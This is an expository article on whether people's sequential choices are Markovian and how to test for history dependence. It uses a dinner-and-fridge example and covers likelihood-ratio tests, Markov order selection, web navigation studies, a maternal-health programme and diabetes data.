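# Whether human sequential decisions are Markovian, and how to test for history dependence

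## What does it mean for a person's choices to be Markovian?

A person's choices are Markovian if, once you know their current situation, knowing how they got there does not help you predict their next choice. The term comes from Andrey Markov, a Russian mathematician who studied chains of random events in which each event depends only on the one before it. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often build this property into their models of behaviour, partly because a rule with one entry per situation is far shorter than a rule with one entry per possible past. The property is important in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that existing IRL models of behaviour cannot represent choices that depend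 on the past. Whether people choose in a Markovian way is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what counts as the current situation.

### Dinner as a decision process

Suppose Ines decides every evening what to do about dinner. Her fridge is either stocked or bare. Each choice brings some enjoyment tonight and affects whether the fridge is stocked tomorrow.

| Fridge tonight | Choice | Enjoyment | Fridge tomorrow |
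|---|---|---|---|
| Stocked | Cook | 4 | Stocked or bare, with even odds |
| Stocked | Takeaway | 2 | Stocked |
| Bare | Shop, then cook | 1 | Stocked |
| Bare | Takeaway | 2 | Bare |

The condition of the fridge is the *state*, the description of the current situation that a model conditions on. What Ines does about dinner is her *action*, and the enjoyment score is the *reward*. The *history* is all the states, actions and rewards before tonight. Her *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The whole table is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

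Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, require a state to contain all the information relevant to what happens next, so that the state and action together determine the rewards and the probability of each next state. This requirement does not concern what goes on in Ines's head. They also leave past rewards out of the history, reasoning that these can be worked out from the past states and actions. That is true of the table above, but not of a gambling task in which the same choice can pay well one time and badly the next, so an analyst of such a task has to keep the rewards in the record.

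Ines's policy is Markovian if

P(action | state, time, history) = P(action | state, time)

for every history that could have led to that state at that time. There are two ways for her to face a bare fridge on Wednesday. Either she cooked on Tuesday and used up the food, or the fridge was already bare on Tuesday and she ordered in. If she orders a takeaway on such a Wednesday with probability 0.6 whichever way she got there, she meets the condition on Wednesdays. If the probability is 0.8 after a night of cooking and 0.3 after a takeaway, her policy is *history-dependent*, or non-Markovian. The condition does not require her to be predictable. Someone who tosses a coin every evening has a perfectly Markovian policy.

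A Markovian policy can depend on the time step, which appears on both sides of the equation, but people sometimes mistake this for dependence on the past. Suppose Ines leaves on Monday for a month. If her fridge is bare, she goes shopping on any evening up to Saturday, but on Sunday she orders in because most food bought that day would rot. Her policy is still Markovian, even though the same state leads to different actions on different dates. All the histories that could precede a given Sunday are equally long, so the date doesn't distinguish between them. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) calls a policy *stationary* only if it uses the state alone. He also notes that the time step can be made part of the state by giving every period its own copy of the states, so that "bare on Saturday" and "bare on Sunday" become two states. Time counted from something Ines did,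 however, is part of her history. If she cooks less towards the end of the week because she has cooked four nights running, her choice depends on history, whereas cooking less because the week is ending is dependence on time.

### Environment, policy and reward

Someone who calls a decision problem "Markovian" may mean that the environment is Markovian, that the person's policy is, or that the reward depends only on the current state and action. An MDP has a Markovian environment and this kind of reward, but Puterman and Chan warn that the decision maker may still follow a history-dependent rule, in which case the resulting sequence of states and actions need not be a Markov chain. Each of the three claims can be true or false regardless of the others, as the fridge example shows.

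If the table stays the same but Ines follows a rule of never doing the same thing two nights in a row, only her policy stops being Markovian. The fridge still behaves as the table describes, and her enjoyment still depends only on tonight's fridge and tonight's dinner.

Now suppose she again decides by looking in the fridge, but food keeps for just two evenings after a shopping trip. If the fridge was stocked both last night and tonight, it will be bare tomorrow whatever she does, but if it was bare last night, tonight's food may well last. Tomorrow's state therefore depends on last night's as well as tonight's, so the environment is no longer Markovian, though the policy and the reward are. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) states the assumption that fails here: given the current state and action, no earlier state, action or reward changes the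 distribution of the next state and the current reward.

The reward can be the only part that is not Markovian. Suppose the long-lasting food is back, and a takeaway is worth 2 to Ines, but only 1 if she also had one the night before. She may still order whenever the fridge is bare, out of indifference or inattention, and then her policy remains Markovian even though her reward is not. Choosing different numbers cannot always make a reward Markovian. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examines three ways of specifying a task and proves that, for each, some environments have tasks that no reward depending only on the current situation can express.

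### Why the best policy can ignore the past

If the goal in an MDP is to maximize expected return (the average sum of rewards over a whole episode), then some Markovian policy is optimal, even among policies that depend on the past.

We can see why by working backwards from Ines's last evening. On Sunday a stocked fridge is worth 4, because she cooks, and a bare one is worth 2, because she orders in. On Saturday, cooking from a stocked fridge gives 4 that night plus an even chance of 4 or 2 on Sunday, for an expected total of 7, while a takeaway gives 2 + 4 = 6. With a bare fridge, shopping gives 1 + 4 = 5 and a takeaway gives 2 + 2 = 4. So on Saturday a stocked fridge is worth 7 and a bare one 5, and Friday's calculation uses those two numbers in the same way. Nothing from earlier in the week enters the calculation. Past dinners do not change which options are open or where they lead, and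 the enjoyment she has already had adds the same amount to every option, so it cannot change their ranking.

Grand-Clément proves a stronger version for problems that never end and in which later rewards count for progressively less. These problems have an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, regardless of the time step. The main step of the proof is that, after any history, the expected value of a history-dependent policy is a weighted average over the available actions. That average cannot exceed the value of the best action, which depends only on the state.

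An example from Puterman and Chan shows how much reward can be lost by ignoring this. In a two-period problem with two states, they describe a policy whose last action in one of the states depends on where the process began. In that state, one action gives a certain reward of −5 and the other gives 2 on average, however the process arrived. The policy takes the worse action after one of the two starting states. Replacing it with the better action raises the expected total reward from that starting state from 6 to 7.4 and makes the policy Markovian.

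The theorem concerns which policies are optimal and does not predict what people do. Ines could be Markovian without being optimal, for example if she ordered a takeaway every night. She could also be optimal and history-dependent, if two actions were exactly tied and she chose between them based on what happened yesterday. The theorem also holds only under certain conditions. If food spoils after two evenings, the recorded state no longer fully describes the environment, and a policy that keeps track of shopping trips may beat every policy that does not. If Ines cares about the spread of possible returns as well as their average, the rewards she has already collected no longer add equally to every option's worth. Lazzati and Metelli note that an optimal Markovian policy may then not exist unless the running total of rewards becomes part of the state. A history-dependent choice is therefore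 not, by itself, a sign of error.

A related theorem in the lecture notes *Markovian Policy* shows that, for every history-dependent policy in an MDP and any starting state, one can construct a randomised Markovian policy that gives each state-action pair the same probability at each step. Counting how often Ines orders in when the fridge is bare on a Wednesday therefore cannot reveal history dependence, however many Wednesdays are counted. A test for history dependence also has to take into account what happened before each of those Wednesdays.

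### How much of the past belongs in the state?

Any policy is Markovian if the state is defined as the entire history, because nothing is then left outside the state that could improve the prediction. The question "are people Markovian?" therefore has no answer until the state is defined. The useful empirical question is which *short* summary of the past is sufficient, and whether the current situation alone is enough.

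The *Markov order* is the number of most recent states, counting the current one, needed to predict what comes next, along with the actions taken in between. An ordinary MDP has order one. The fridge in which food keeps for two evenings has order two, because its contents last night and tonight together determine what can happen tomorrow. Shi and colleagues call this the look-back period of an environment and show that treating the last few observations as a single larger state recovers an ordinary MDP. Policies also have a Markov order. Ines's rule of never repeating herself depends on last night's action and nothing earlier.

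A short summary can also depend on events from long ago. "The number of evenings since I last cooked" is one number, but it may reach back weeks. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the general test for the environment: a summary is good enough if the available actions, the costs of each step and the probabilities of the next state depend on the history only through that summary. Predicting a person takes a separate test, because people may respond to things that don't affect their prospects. If Ines always orders in on the evening after her football team loses, a state that predicts her choices has to include last night's score, even though the score doesn't affect what is in her fridge.

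Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, looks for the smallest summary of a person's history that preserves their preferences. He merges two histories into one state when they end in the same physical state, when the person values each possible future plan the same after either history, and when this stays true after any further step that both histories share. Under his assumptions, which include that the person's preferences are consistent over time, no smaller addition to the physical state will support a step-by-step evaluation of plans. The result takes the person's preferences as fully known. It does not establish how large the summary is for any actual person, and nobody can infer the summary from a record of choices without further assumptions.

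### Where history dependence comes from

People who face the same state twice may act differently because they have learned something in between. Suppose the takeaway has a new cook, and Ines thinks the cook is equally likely to be good or poor. A good cook's meals are good 80 per cent of the time, and a poor cook's 40 per cent. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the cook is good becomes 2/3 after one good meal, or 1/4 after one bad meal. She then has good reason to order again after the good meal but not after the bad one, even if the fridge is equally bare both times.

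Her *belief*, the probability she assigns to the cook being good, condenses all the meals so far into one number. Three good meals and one bad one produce the same belief in whatever order they came. Haskell describes the belief state as the classical example of a derived state that restores the Markov property. It also shows the limits of Markov order: as long as the cook stays the same, a meal from two months ago counts for as much as last night's, so no fixed number of recent evenings is sufficient. Shi and colleagues make the corresponding point about environments with a hidden state, a variable that matters but is missing from the record, where in general no window of past observations restores the property. (Hidden states also cause trouble for tests of history dependence.)

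Preferences over whole sequences are another source of history dependence. Ines may know everything about the cook and still not want a third takeaway in a row. The past changes what she wants but not what she expects. Haskell reviews models in which people's taste for consumption depends on what they have become used to, and others in which their tolerance for risk shifts with past disappointment or elation. He distinguishes the memory used for prediction and evaluating risk from the memory that affects current taste, though he can separate the two only under extra conditions. In some of his examples, the same remembered history is used for both.

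The past can also affect choices through habit and the limits of memory, rather than through reasons. Economists use "habit" for an acquired taste, which is a preference, whereas psychologists often mean a tendency to repeat an action regardless of how it turned out. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model*, found evidence for the psychologists' kind in seven datasets with 594 participants. In the main version of the task, people saw between two and six pictures per block and had to learn by trial and error which of three responses went with each. With few pictures, they avoided responses that had already proved wrong. With six, they no longer did so in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size, and late in learning, people in two datasets repeated an old mistake more often than they made the other possible one. The model that fitted best combined a quick but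 limited working memory with a slow process that strengthened whatever response the person had made to a picture, right or wrong. In simulations of a simple two-option task, the slow process alone performed at chance. Combined with working memory, it learned well, because memory guided the early choices and so the responses it strengthened were mostly good ones.

If the state in that task is only the picture on the screen, all of this is history dependence. Some of it is ordinary learning about which response is correct, but the repeated mistakes are harder to explain that way. A similar pattern appears in a task where people repeatedly chose among four keys for points and the visible options never changed. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports a model of those choices in which the latest reward for a key overwrites its previous value,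 while the values of unchosen keys drift towards a recent average of all rewards. The fitted model predicts that a high reward on the last trial encourages people to repeat their choice, while high rewards before that encourage them to switch. A person with perfect memory and stable beliefs about the four keys would have little reason to behave this way.

Repetition alone does not distinguish these sources. If Ines orders in tonight because she ordered in last night, she may have learned that the cook is good, may have grown fond of the food, or may simply be repeating herself. Her choice after a bad meal is more informative. If she is learning, she should become less likely to order again, whereas under the slow process in Collins's model, a bad meal strengthens the tendency to order just as a good one would.

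## How is history dependence measured when states and actions can be counted?

An analyst has to show that Ines repeats herself on evenings when her fridge is in the same condition before trying to explain why. If the record contains only a few states and actions, and each comes up often, showing the repetition takes little more than counting.

### Comparing choices in the same state

Suppose Ines has kept a diary, and the analyst picks out 200 evenings on which the fridge was stocked. The analyst has to hold the state fixed because last night's dinner affects what is in the fridge tonight, so Ines's dinners could be correlated from one night to the next even if she chose only by looking in the fridge. The analyst then sorts the 200 evenings by what Ines did the night before.

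| Last night | Cooked tonight | Ordered in tonight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooked | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Ordered in | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

If last night's dinner makes no difference, the probability of cooking is the same in both rows. The best estimate of it is 110/200, or 0.55, so we would expect about 55 home-cooked dinners and 45 takeaways in each row. The likelihood-ratio statistic G measures how far the observed counts O are from these expected counts E:

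G = 2 × Σ O ln(O/E)

= 2 × [70 ln(70/55) + 30 ln(30/45) + 40 ln(40/55) + 60 ln(60/45)] ≈ 18.5

The likelihood of a model is the probability of the recorded choices if the model is true. G is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the likelihood of a model with a separate cooking probability for each row to that of a model with one probability for both. The first model has one more free probability than the second, so G has one degree of freedom. If last night's dinner made no difference, G would exceed 3.84 by chance in about 5 per cent of large samples and reach 18.5 or more in about 2 out of 100,000. The analyst can therefore reject the hypothesis that Ines's choice depends only on the stocked fridge.

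This assumes that her probabilities stay the same throughout the diary. If they change with the time step, as a Markovian policy allows, each time step needs its own table. Each state also needs its own table, and the analyst adds up the G values and the degrees of freedom across the tables. The rows can represent any feature of the history, such as the last reward or the dinner before last, but a finding of no dependence applies only to the feature tested. Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis (2015), in *Markov chain order estimation with parametric significance tests of conditional mutual information*, point out that a process can depend on something several steps back and still show no dependence at a shorter lag. They suggest checking a few lags beyond the first one that shows no dependence.

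### How much does the past help?

G does not tell us how strong the dependence is, because it grows with the number of choices. *Conditional mutual information* does. It measures how much the history tells us about the next action once the state is known:

I = Σ P(state, history, action) × log [P(action | state, history) / P(action | state)]

If the policy is Markovian, the ratio in brackets is always 1 and the information is zero. When the analyst estimates the probabilities from a table of N choices, each term becomes (O/N) × ln(O/E). The terms add up to G/2N, which means that

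G = 2N × estimated information in nats.

For Ines, this gives 18.5/400, or about 0.046 nats (0.067 bits) per choice. Someone who knows only that the fridge is stocked has 0.99 bits of uncertainty about whether she will cook, so learning about last night's dinner removes about 7 per cent of it. Always guessing that she will repeat the previous night's choice would be right on 65 per cent of these evenings, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing "cook".

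Because of the factor N, a large sample can make a tiny dependence significant. If someone cooked 51 per cent of the time after cooking and 49 per cent after a takeaway, about 46,000 evenings split equally between the two rows would again give a G of 18.5. But last night's dinner would provide only 0.0003 bits per choice and raise the forecaster's success rate from 50 to 51 per cent. In a small sample, a much larger dependence can fail to reach significance. If Ines's diary had only 20 such evenings in the same proportions (7, 3, 4 and 6), the estimated information would still be 0.067 bits, but G would be 1.85, which is well within the range expected by chance.

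The estimate is also too high on average, since chance differences between the rows always count as information. Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis use a correction that comes to 1/(2N) nats for a table with two rows and two columns. That is a negligible 0.004 bits for 200 evenings, but 0.036 bits for 20 evenings, more than half of the estimate. They also describe a test that does not rely on a theoretical distribution. It shuffles the sequence many times, recalculates the information each time, and checks whether the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. Shuffling is very slow for long sequences, and in their simulations one of their formulas performed about as well.

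### Choosing a Markov order

Dinners before last night's may also influence Ines. To find out how far back the dependence goes, researchers fit Markov models of increasing order and compare them. A model of order zero does not use the current state. A model of any order above one needs separate probabilities for every possible sequence of recent states.

Picking the order with the highest likelihood does not work, because a higher-order model's best fit to the same data is never worse than a lower-order model's. The higher-order model can always reproduce the lower-order one by using the same probabilities whatever the older states were. Singer, Helic and colleagues demonstrated this in *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* (2014), using clicks that a computer had picked at random from 26 states. The likelihood rose with the order even though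 no click depended on earlier ones.

Higher orders also need far more data. A model of order k with V states has V^k × (V − 1) free probabilities (Petrović and Scholtes, 2020, *Learning the Markov order of paths in a network*). With 17 states, that is 272 at order one, 4,624 at order two and 78,608 at order three. Most of the longer histories will occur rarely or never, so estimates of what follows them will be unreliable.

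One solution is to penalise models for their complexity. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both start from the maximised likelihood L and add a charge for each of the p free probabilities:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2p

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln N

The model with the lowest score is preferred. In Ines's table, letting the two rows differ lowers −2 ln L by G, or 18.5, and adds one free probability. The penalty for the extra probability is 2 points under AIC and ln 200, or 5.3 points, under BIC, so both criteria favour the model with memory. With only 20 evenings, G is 1.85 and both favour the model without it. They can also disagree. For the person who cooks 51 or 49 per cent of the time, 10,000 evenings would give a G of 4, which is more than the AIC penalty but less than the BIC penalty, which is then 9.2. At 46,000 evenings BIC also favours the model with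 memory, though the memory is no more useful than before. A penalty reduces the risk of mistaking chance for memory, but it doesn't show whether the dependence is large.

Another solution is to fit each model on part of the record and see how well it predicts the rest. The *held-out gain* is the average improvement in the log probability of the new choices, in bits per choice. Unlike the in-sample gain, it can be negative. Suppose that on later evenings Ines cooks 60 per cent of the time after cooking and 50 per cent of the time after a takeaway. Her choices still depend on the past, but an analyst who predicts 70 and 40 per cent from the first table will do 0.024 bits per choice worse than one who predicts 55 per cent every time. Held-out gain therefore measures how useful a fitted model of the memory is, and it can understate the amount of memory.

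Neither AIC nor BIC is fully reliable. Singer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AIC can overestimate the order however large the sample is, while BIC finds the true order with enough data but does poorly with little. Both criteria can also underestimate the order of paths through a network, such as clicks on a website, because most pages don't link to each other and the usual formula counts many probabilities that must be zero. Scholtes (2017), in *When is a Network a Network?*, simulated paths of order four through a network of ten points and thirty links. AIC needed more than 50,000 paths to find the right order and BIC more than 350,000, whereas a likelihood-ratio test that counted only possible paths needed about 300.

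Petrović and Scholtes later corrected a mistake in that test's count of free probabilities, and found that the corrected test tends to choose too high an order. In simulations with a true order of two, its false alarm rate was supposed to be at most 5 per cent but exceeded 50 per cent at some sample sizes. They recommend a Bayesian method, which averages the likelihood over all values of the probabilities instead of using the best-fitting ones, so that unnecessary probabilities lower a model's score. In the same simulations, BIC needed more than 140 times as much data as this method to find the right order reliably.

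### Regression on earlier choices

A full table of histories is often too large to fill. With two actions and ten past evenings, there are 1,024 possible histories for each state. Regression on lagged choices replaces this table with a short formula:

log odds of cooking tonight = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀x₁₀

Here x₁ is 1 if Ines cooked last night and 0 if she did not, x₂ describes the night before that, and so on. The model needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024. The analyst can add terms for the current state and for past rewards, and test whether the coefficients on the past are all zero by comparing likelihoods with and without them. With last night's dinner as the only lag, the model fits Ines's table exactly. The odds of cooking are 70 to 30 after cooking and 40 to 60 after a takeaway, which gives an odds ratio of 3.5. The coefficient b₁ is therefore ln 3.5, or about 1.25, and the likelihood-ratio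 test gives the same G of 18.5.

The saving depends on each past choice contributing separately to the log odds. If Ines cooks only after two identical dinners in a row, whether home-cooked or takeaway, each dinner alone may predict nothing, and the formula will miss the pattern unless the analyst includes a term for the combination. *Linear Additive Markov Processes* (Kumar, Raghu and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to sequences with many states. In its model, states from long ago can affect the next step without a separate set of probabilities for every possible history, and the data determine how much weight each lag gets.

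### Are web users Markovian?

Web browsing suits these methods because websites record enormous numbers of choices. The state is usually the current page, and the action is the link the user chooses. Because the link determines the next page, the Markov order of the page sequence also describes the user's policy. The original PageRank, Google's method for ranking pages, assumes a surfer whose next page depends only on the current one.

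In *Are web users really Markovian?*, Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2012) applied order-estimation tests to data from several web settings and concluded that users are not Markovian. Meiss, Gonçalves and colleagues (2010) had already found that the traffic of about a thousand users had several properties that Markovian models could not reproduce.

Singer and colleagues came to a different conclusion about pages. Their largest dataset contained 1.8 million paths and 10.8 million page visits across 360,417 pages from the Wikigame, in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Likelihood rose with the order of the Markov chain, but the likelihood-ratio test, AIC, BIC, Bayesian comparison and prediction of held-out clicks did not support an order above zero.

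Order zero would mean that the page a player is on does not help to predict the next one, which cannot be right when players move mainly by following links. Singer and colleagues attribute this result to a shortage of data and consider order one plausible. An average page had only about 30 visits, while even an order-one model has about 130 billion free parameters if one ignores which pages link to which. The result shows that the data could not support a more complex model of this kind, and is very weak evidence that players forget where they have been.

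When Singer and colleagues replaced each page with its topic, the same methods found memory.

| Dataset | Paths | Clicks or page visits | Topics | Preferred order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikigame | 1,799,015 | 10,758,242 | 25 | 2 (AIC: 3) |
| Wikispeedia | 43,772 | 259,019 | 15 | 2 |
| MSNBC | 624,383 | 4,333,359 | 17 | 3 (BIC: 2) |

Wikispeedia is a similar game on a smaller version of Wikipedia, and the MSNBC data cover ordinary visits to a news site over one day. In the Wikigame and MSNBC data, the longer people had stayed in a topic, the more likely they were to stay in it for another click. Someone on their third sports page in a row was therefore more likely to click on another sports page than someone who had just arrived from the front page.

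The two papers' conclusions are compatible. Chierichetti and colleagues ask whether the Markov property holds, and with enough data they can reject it even if the dependence is slight. Singer and colleagues ask which order is worth using given the data they have, and a dependence can be real but not worth estimating. Their results for pages and topics do not conflict either, since the states are different. Memory is easier to detect with few topics, but grouping pages can also create apparent memory where there was none. In the games, earlier clicks may also reveal the target page, which is not part of the state.

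Singer and colleagues argue that Chierichetti and colleagues compared likelihoods without allowing for the complexity of the higher-order models. This criticism seems inconsistent with the 2012 paper. According to its abstract, the main result is based on statistical tests of order, and its reference list includes work on BIC and another order estimator.

Later analyses of Wikispeedia support the explanation that data were too scarce. Scholtes used 39,846 paths and only the 100 most visited articles, and found order two. Petrović and Scholtes used the whole network of 4,592 articles and 239,764 links, with 475,889 recorded clicks, and found order one with all four of their methods. There were only about two clicks per link, too few to learn how the use of each link depends on the previous page.

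*Wikipedia Reader Navigation* (Arora, Gerlach and colleagues, 2022) measured the size of history dependence instead of looking for the best order. The researchers compared real reading sequences from Wikipedia's server logs for March 2021, in eight languages, with artificial sequences that had the same starting pages and lengths. A program generated each step of the artificial sequences from the current page alone, using the real frequency of each click. The real and artificial sequences differed significantly, but usually not by much.

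For each page with more than 100 sequences passing through it, Arora and colleagues calculated how much information the previous page gives about the next one. Their measure is a version of mutual information that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and corrects for the upward bias in small samples. It was above 0.1 for fewer than 10 per cent of pages and above 0.6 for fewer than 0.1 per cent. Where readers had come from therefore made little difference on most pages but a great deal on a few.

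They also trained a model to predict the next article from the last two, once on real sequences and once on the memoryless ones, and tested both versions on held-out real sequences. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank the model gave the correct article, so a perfect model would score 1. In English, the version trained on real sequences scored 0.369 and the version trained on memoryless ones scored 0.325. Memory improved the score by about 14 per cent, a modest gain. Three quarters of the English sequences were only two pages long, so memory could not help with them. These results average over huge numbers of readers, so they do not rule out strong memory in some of them.

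### A maternal-health programme

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends weekly automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many gradually stop listening, so health workers also make support calls, but they can reach only a few per cent of the women each week. In *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World*, Danassis, Verma and colleagues (2023) asked whether the current week's listening was enough to predict the next week's, as earlier methods for deciding whom to call had assumed.

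Here the state is the woman's behaviour, and the action is the programme's decision to call her. Danassis and colleagues reduced listening time to two states: engaged, if she heard more than 30 seconds of a message of up to two minutes, and not engaged otherwise. For models of order one to seven, they estimated the probability of each change of state by counting, then calculated the average log-likelihood of the women's records. This average improved on the order-one model by about 10 per cent at order two and by up to 23 per cent at order seven. They concluded that the women's behaviour was not Markovian.

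The likelihoods do not appear to be held out. The paper splits the data into training, validation and test sets for its later forecasting models, but for this comparison it describes calculating the likelihoods for every record in the dataset and mentions no separate set of women. Some improvement was therefore guaranteed, whether or not the women's histories mattered.

Overfitting probably explains very little of the 23 per cent improvement. If the order-seven model uses the last seven states and the current decision to call, it has 256 free probabilities, against 4 for order one. On average, 252 useless extra probabilities would raise the total log-likelihood by about 126 nats. The dataset the paper describes has complete records for 11,256 women over 31 weeks, so this would be about 0.01 nats per woman. Even if the order-one model left only 0.3 nats of uncertainty each week, a 23 per cent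 improvement would be about 2 nats per woman. Including earlier calls would add more probabilities, but calls were too rare for most of them to matter.

The first few weeks are a more serious concern. Scholtes notes that the standard likelihood of an order-k model leaves out the first k steps of every path, because the model lacks the history to predict them. In a 31-week record, an order-one model predicts 30 weeks and an order-seven model only 24. If Danassis and colleagues summed the log-likelihood over each woman's record without correcting for this, the order-seven total would look about 20 per cent better even if memory were useless. They do not say how they handled the first weeks. At order two the same problem would account for only about 3 of the 10 percentage points, so the evidence that last week's state is not enough is stronger than the evidence for a memory of seven weeks. Scoring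 every model on the same weeks, for women whose records were not used to fit it, would settle how much the longer history helps. Even then, the gain might partly reflect lasting differences between the women or the reduction of listening time to two states.

Danassis and colleagues also tested whether using a longer history helps in practice by simulating support calls to 2,252 women from the same programme. Their method, which forecasts listening from the previous eight weeks, prevented 90.8 per cent more drops in engagement than an existing method based on a two-state Markov model. But their method also used the exact listening time and a different rule for choosing whom to call, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the longer history.

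## How is the Markov property tested with continuous measurements?

Counting only works if the same state comes up many times. Suppose Ines's diary gives the weight of the food in her fridge instead of calling the fridge stocked or bare. If the fridge holds 3.412 kg tonight, it may never hold exactly that again, so the analyst cannot compare different histories that led to the same state. Grouping the weights into bands makes counting possible again but, like grouping web pages by topic, can create apparent memory. If anything over 2 kg counts as "stocked", a fridge just above 2 kg is more likely to be bare tomorrow than a full one, and last night's band helps to show which of the two it is. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of measurements, so three measurements with ten bands each give 1,000 states.

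Statisticians treat the Markov property as a case of *conditional independence*, meaning that once the present is known, the past and the future carry no information about each other. Shi (2025) explains in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* that this is much harder to test when the present consists of continuous measurements, especially many of them. Testing higher-order Markov properties is harder still, because each extra step adds measurements to the present.

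### Predicting in both directions

Shi and colleagues use predictions to get around the lack of repeated states. They predict both the next state and the previous state from the present one, then multiply the two errors. If the process is Markovian, the errors are unrelated and their product averages zero.

Suppose we ignore Ines's actions and measure the weight of her food as its distance from the average, in standard deviations. Suppose also that tomorrow's weight is on average 0.75 times tonight's, regardless of earlier weights. If the process has settled down, the best simple guess at last night's weight is also 0.75 times tonight's, and the errors in guessing tomorrow's and last night's weights have an average product of zero. Now suppose tomorrow's weight is on average 0.6 times tonight's plus 0.2 times last night's. The best multiplier for guessing either weight from tonight's alone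 is still 0.75, but the average product of the errors is now 0.0875, because the error in guessing tomorrow's weight depends on last night's.

The analyst has to estimate the multipliers, and mistakes in them can look like memory. Suppose the process has no memory, but the analyst estimates the forward multiplier as 0.65 instead of 0.75. Multiplying the forward error by last night's weight, with no backward prediction, would give an average of 0.075, almost as large as the value real memory produces. With a correct backward prediction, the average returns to zero. If the analyst uses 0.65 for both multipliers, the average is only 0.01, the product of two mistakes of 0.1.

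Only one of the two predictors needs to be accurate. In a Markovian process, the errors of an accurate forward predictor average zero after every possible past. The backward error depends only on past and present values, so the product of the two errors also averages zero, however bad the backward prediction is. The same argument works in the other direction. The errors of an accurate backward predictor average zero whatever happens afterwards, so the product still averages zero when the forward predictor is poor. Statisticians call this property *double robustness*. In practice neither predictor is exact, but the product of two small errors is much smaller than either of them, so researchers can use flexible machine-learning methods that would otherwise bias the test.

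### The forward-backward test

Multiplying ordinary errors can miss some kinds of memory. For example, last night's weight might affect how much tomorrow's weight varies without affecting its average. Shi and colleagues therefore turn each measurement x into a wave, exp(iμx) = cos(μx) + i sin(μx), where μ sets the frequency. The averages of this wave at all frequencies make up the *characteristic function*, which determines the whole distribution of x.

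Let S be the state and X the state and action together. The test uses

Γ(q, μ, ν) = average of {exp(iμ·Sₜ₊q₊₁) − φ(μ | Xₜ₊q)} × {exp(iν·Xₜ₋₁) − ψ(ν | Xₜ)}

where the average runs over all people and time steps. The forward predictor φ estimates the average wave for the next state, given the state and action just before it. The backward predictor ψ estimates the average wave for the previous state and action, given the ones that followed. When q is 0, both predictions start from the same moment. Larger values of q check for memory over longer gaps.

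Shi and colleagues estimate φ and ψ with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They fit the forests on some of the people and calculate the errors on the others, so that overfitting does not distort the errors. In their experiments, they used 100 random pairs of frequencies and nine values of q. Each combination gives a real and an imaginary part, for a total of 1,800 averages. The test statistic is the largest average in absolute value, multiplied by the square root of the number of observations in that average.

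The largest of 1,800 averages is likely to be far from zero by chance, so a threshold designed for a single average would be too low. Shi and colleagues instead estimate how the averages vary together, repeatedly draw random normal numbers with the same variances and covariances, and record the largest each time. They reject the Markov property if the real statistic exceeds a threshold set from these simulated maxima.

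The method also assumes that people choose their actions using only the current state, which is a problem if the analyst wants to test that assumption. If it is false, an accurate forward predictor still makes the average zero in a Markovian environment, but an accurate backward predictor no longer guarantees this when q is greater than 0, because later actions may depend on the earlier state. Mistakes in the forward predictor can then look like memory in the environment.

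### How many hours matter in diabetes?

Repeating the test gives an estimate of the Markov order. The analyst combines the last k observations and the actions between them into one state, and runs the test for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The estimate is the first k at which the test does not reject the Markov property. If the test rejects at every k up to some limit, Shi and colleagues conclude that the process has a hidden state.

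Shi and colleagues applied this procedure to eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes, divided into hours, with 1,100 hours per person. The state consisted of average blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and intensity of exercise, and the action was the amount of insulin. The p-values for orders one to four were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. At the 1 per cent level they used, the estimated order is four, so the model must include data from the last four hours.

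They also checked whether the extra hours were useful for treatment. For each order from one to ten, they learned an insulin policy from three of the patients and estimated its value on the other three, averaging over all 20 ways of dividing the group. A policy scored zero for keeping glucose in the normal range and lost points otherwise. Most of the improvement came from adding a single hour, which raised the estimated value from −90.8 at order one to −57.5 at order two. The best of the ten values was −52.6, at order four.

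The estimate of four is less certain than it looks. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a version of the test that uses neural networks instead of random forests, and applies both versions to data from the same patients.

| Order tested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forests | 0 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.097 | 0.084 |
| Neural networks | 0 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.240 | 0.243 |

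At the 5 per cent level, both versions give order four. At the 1 per cent level, the neural-network version gives order three at most, and at the 10 per cent level, the random-forest version gives order ten. Ye, Zhu and Zhu (2024), in *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process*, applied a different method to a later release of the data with twelve patients and found order two. There is strong evidence that one hour is not enough, but the exact order depends on the method and the threshold.

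These results provide little evidence about how the patients make decisions. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the insulin doses were Markovian, because the patients choose them. But patients also choose their meals and exercise, which are part of the state. A rejection could have a physiological cause, such as a meal continuing to affect glucose for several hours, or a behavioural one, such as people being less likely to eat now if they ate two hours ago. The state also leaves out the time of day, which could be partly inferred from meals in the last few hours.

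### False alarms and missed dependence

The 2020 test can produce far too many false alarms in simulations. Zhou and colleagues adapted it to simulated series whose true order was three. In one model, with 1,500 time steps, the adapted test wrongly rejected order three 93 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent, while their own version did so 6 per cent of the time. They suggest that the 2020 test did poorly because it was not designed for single time series.

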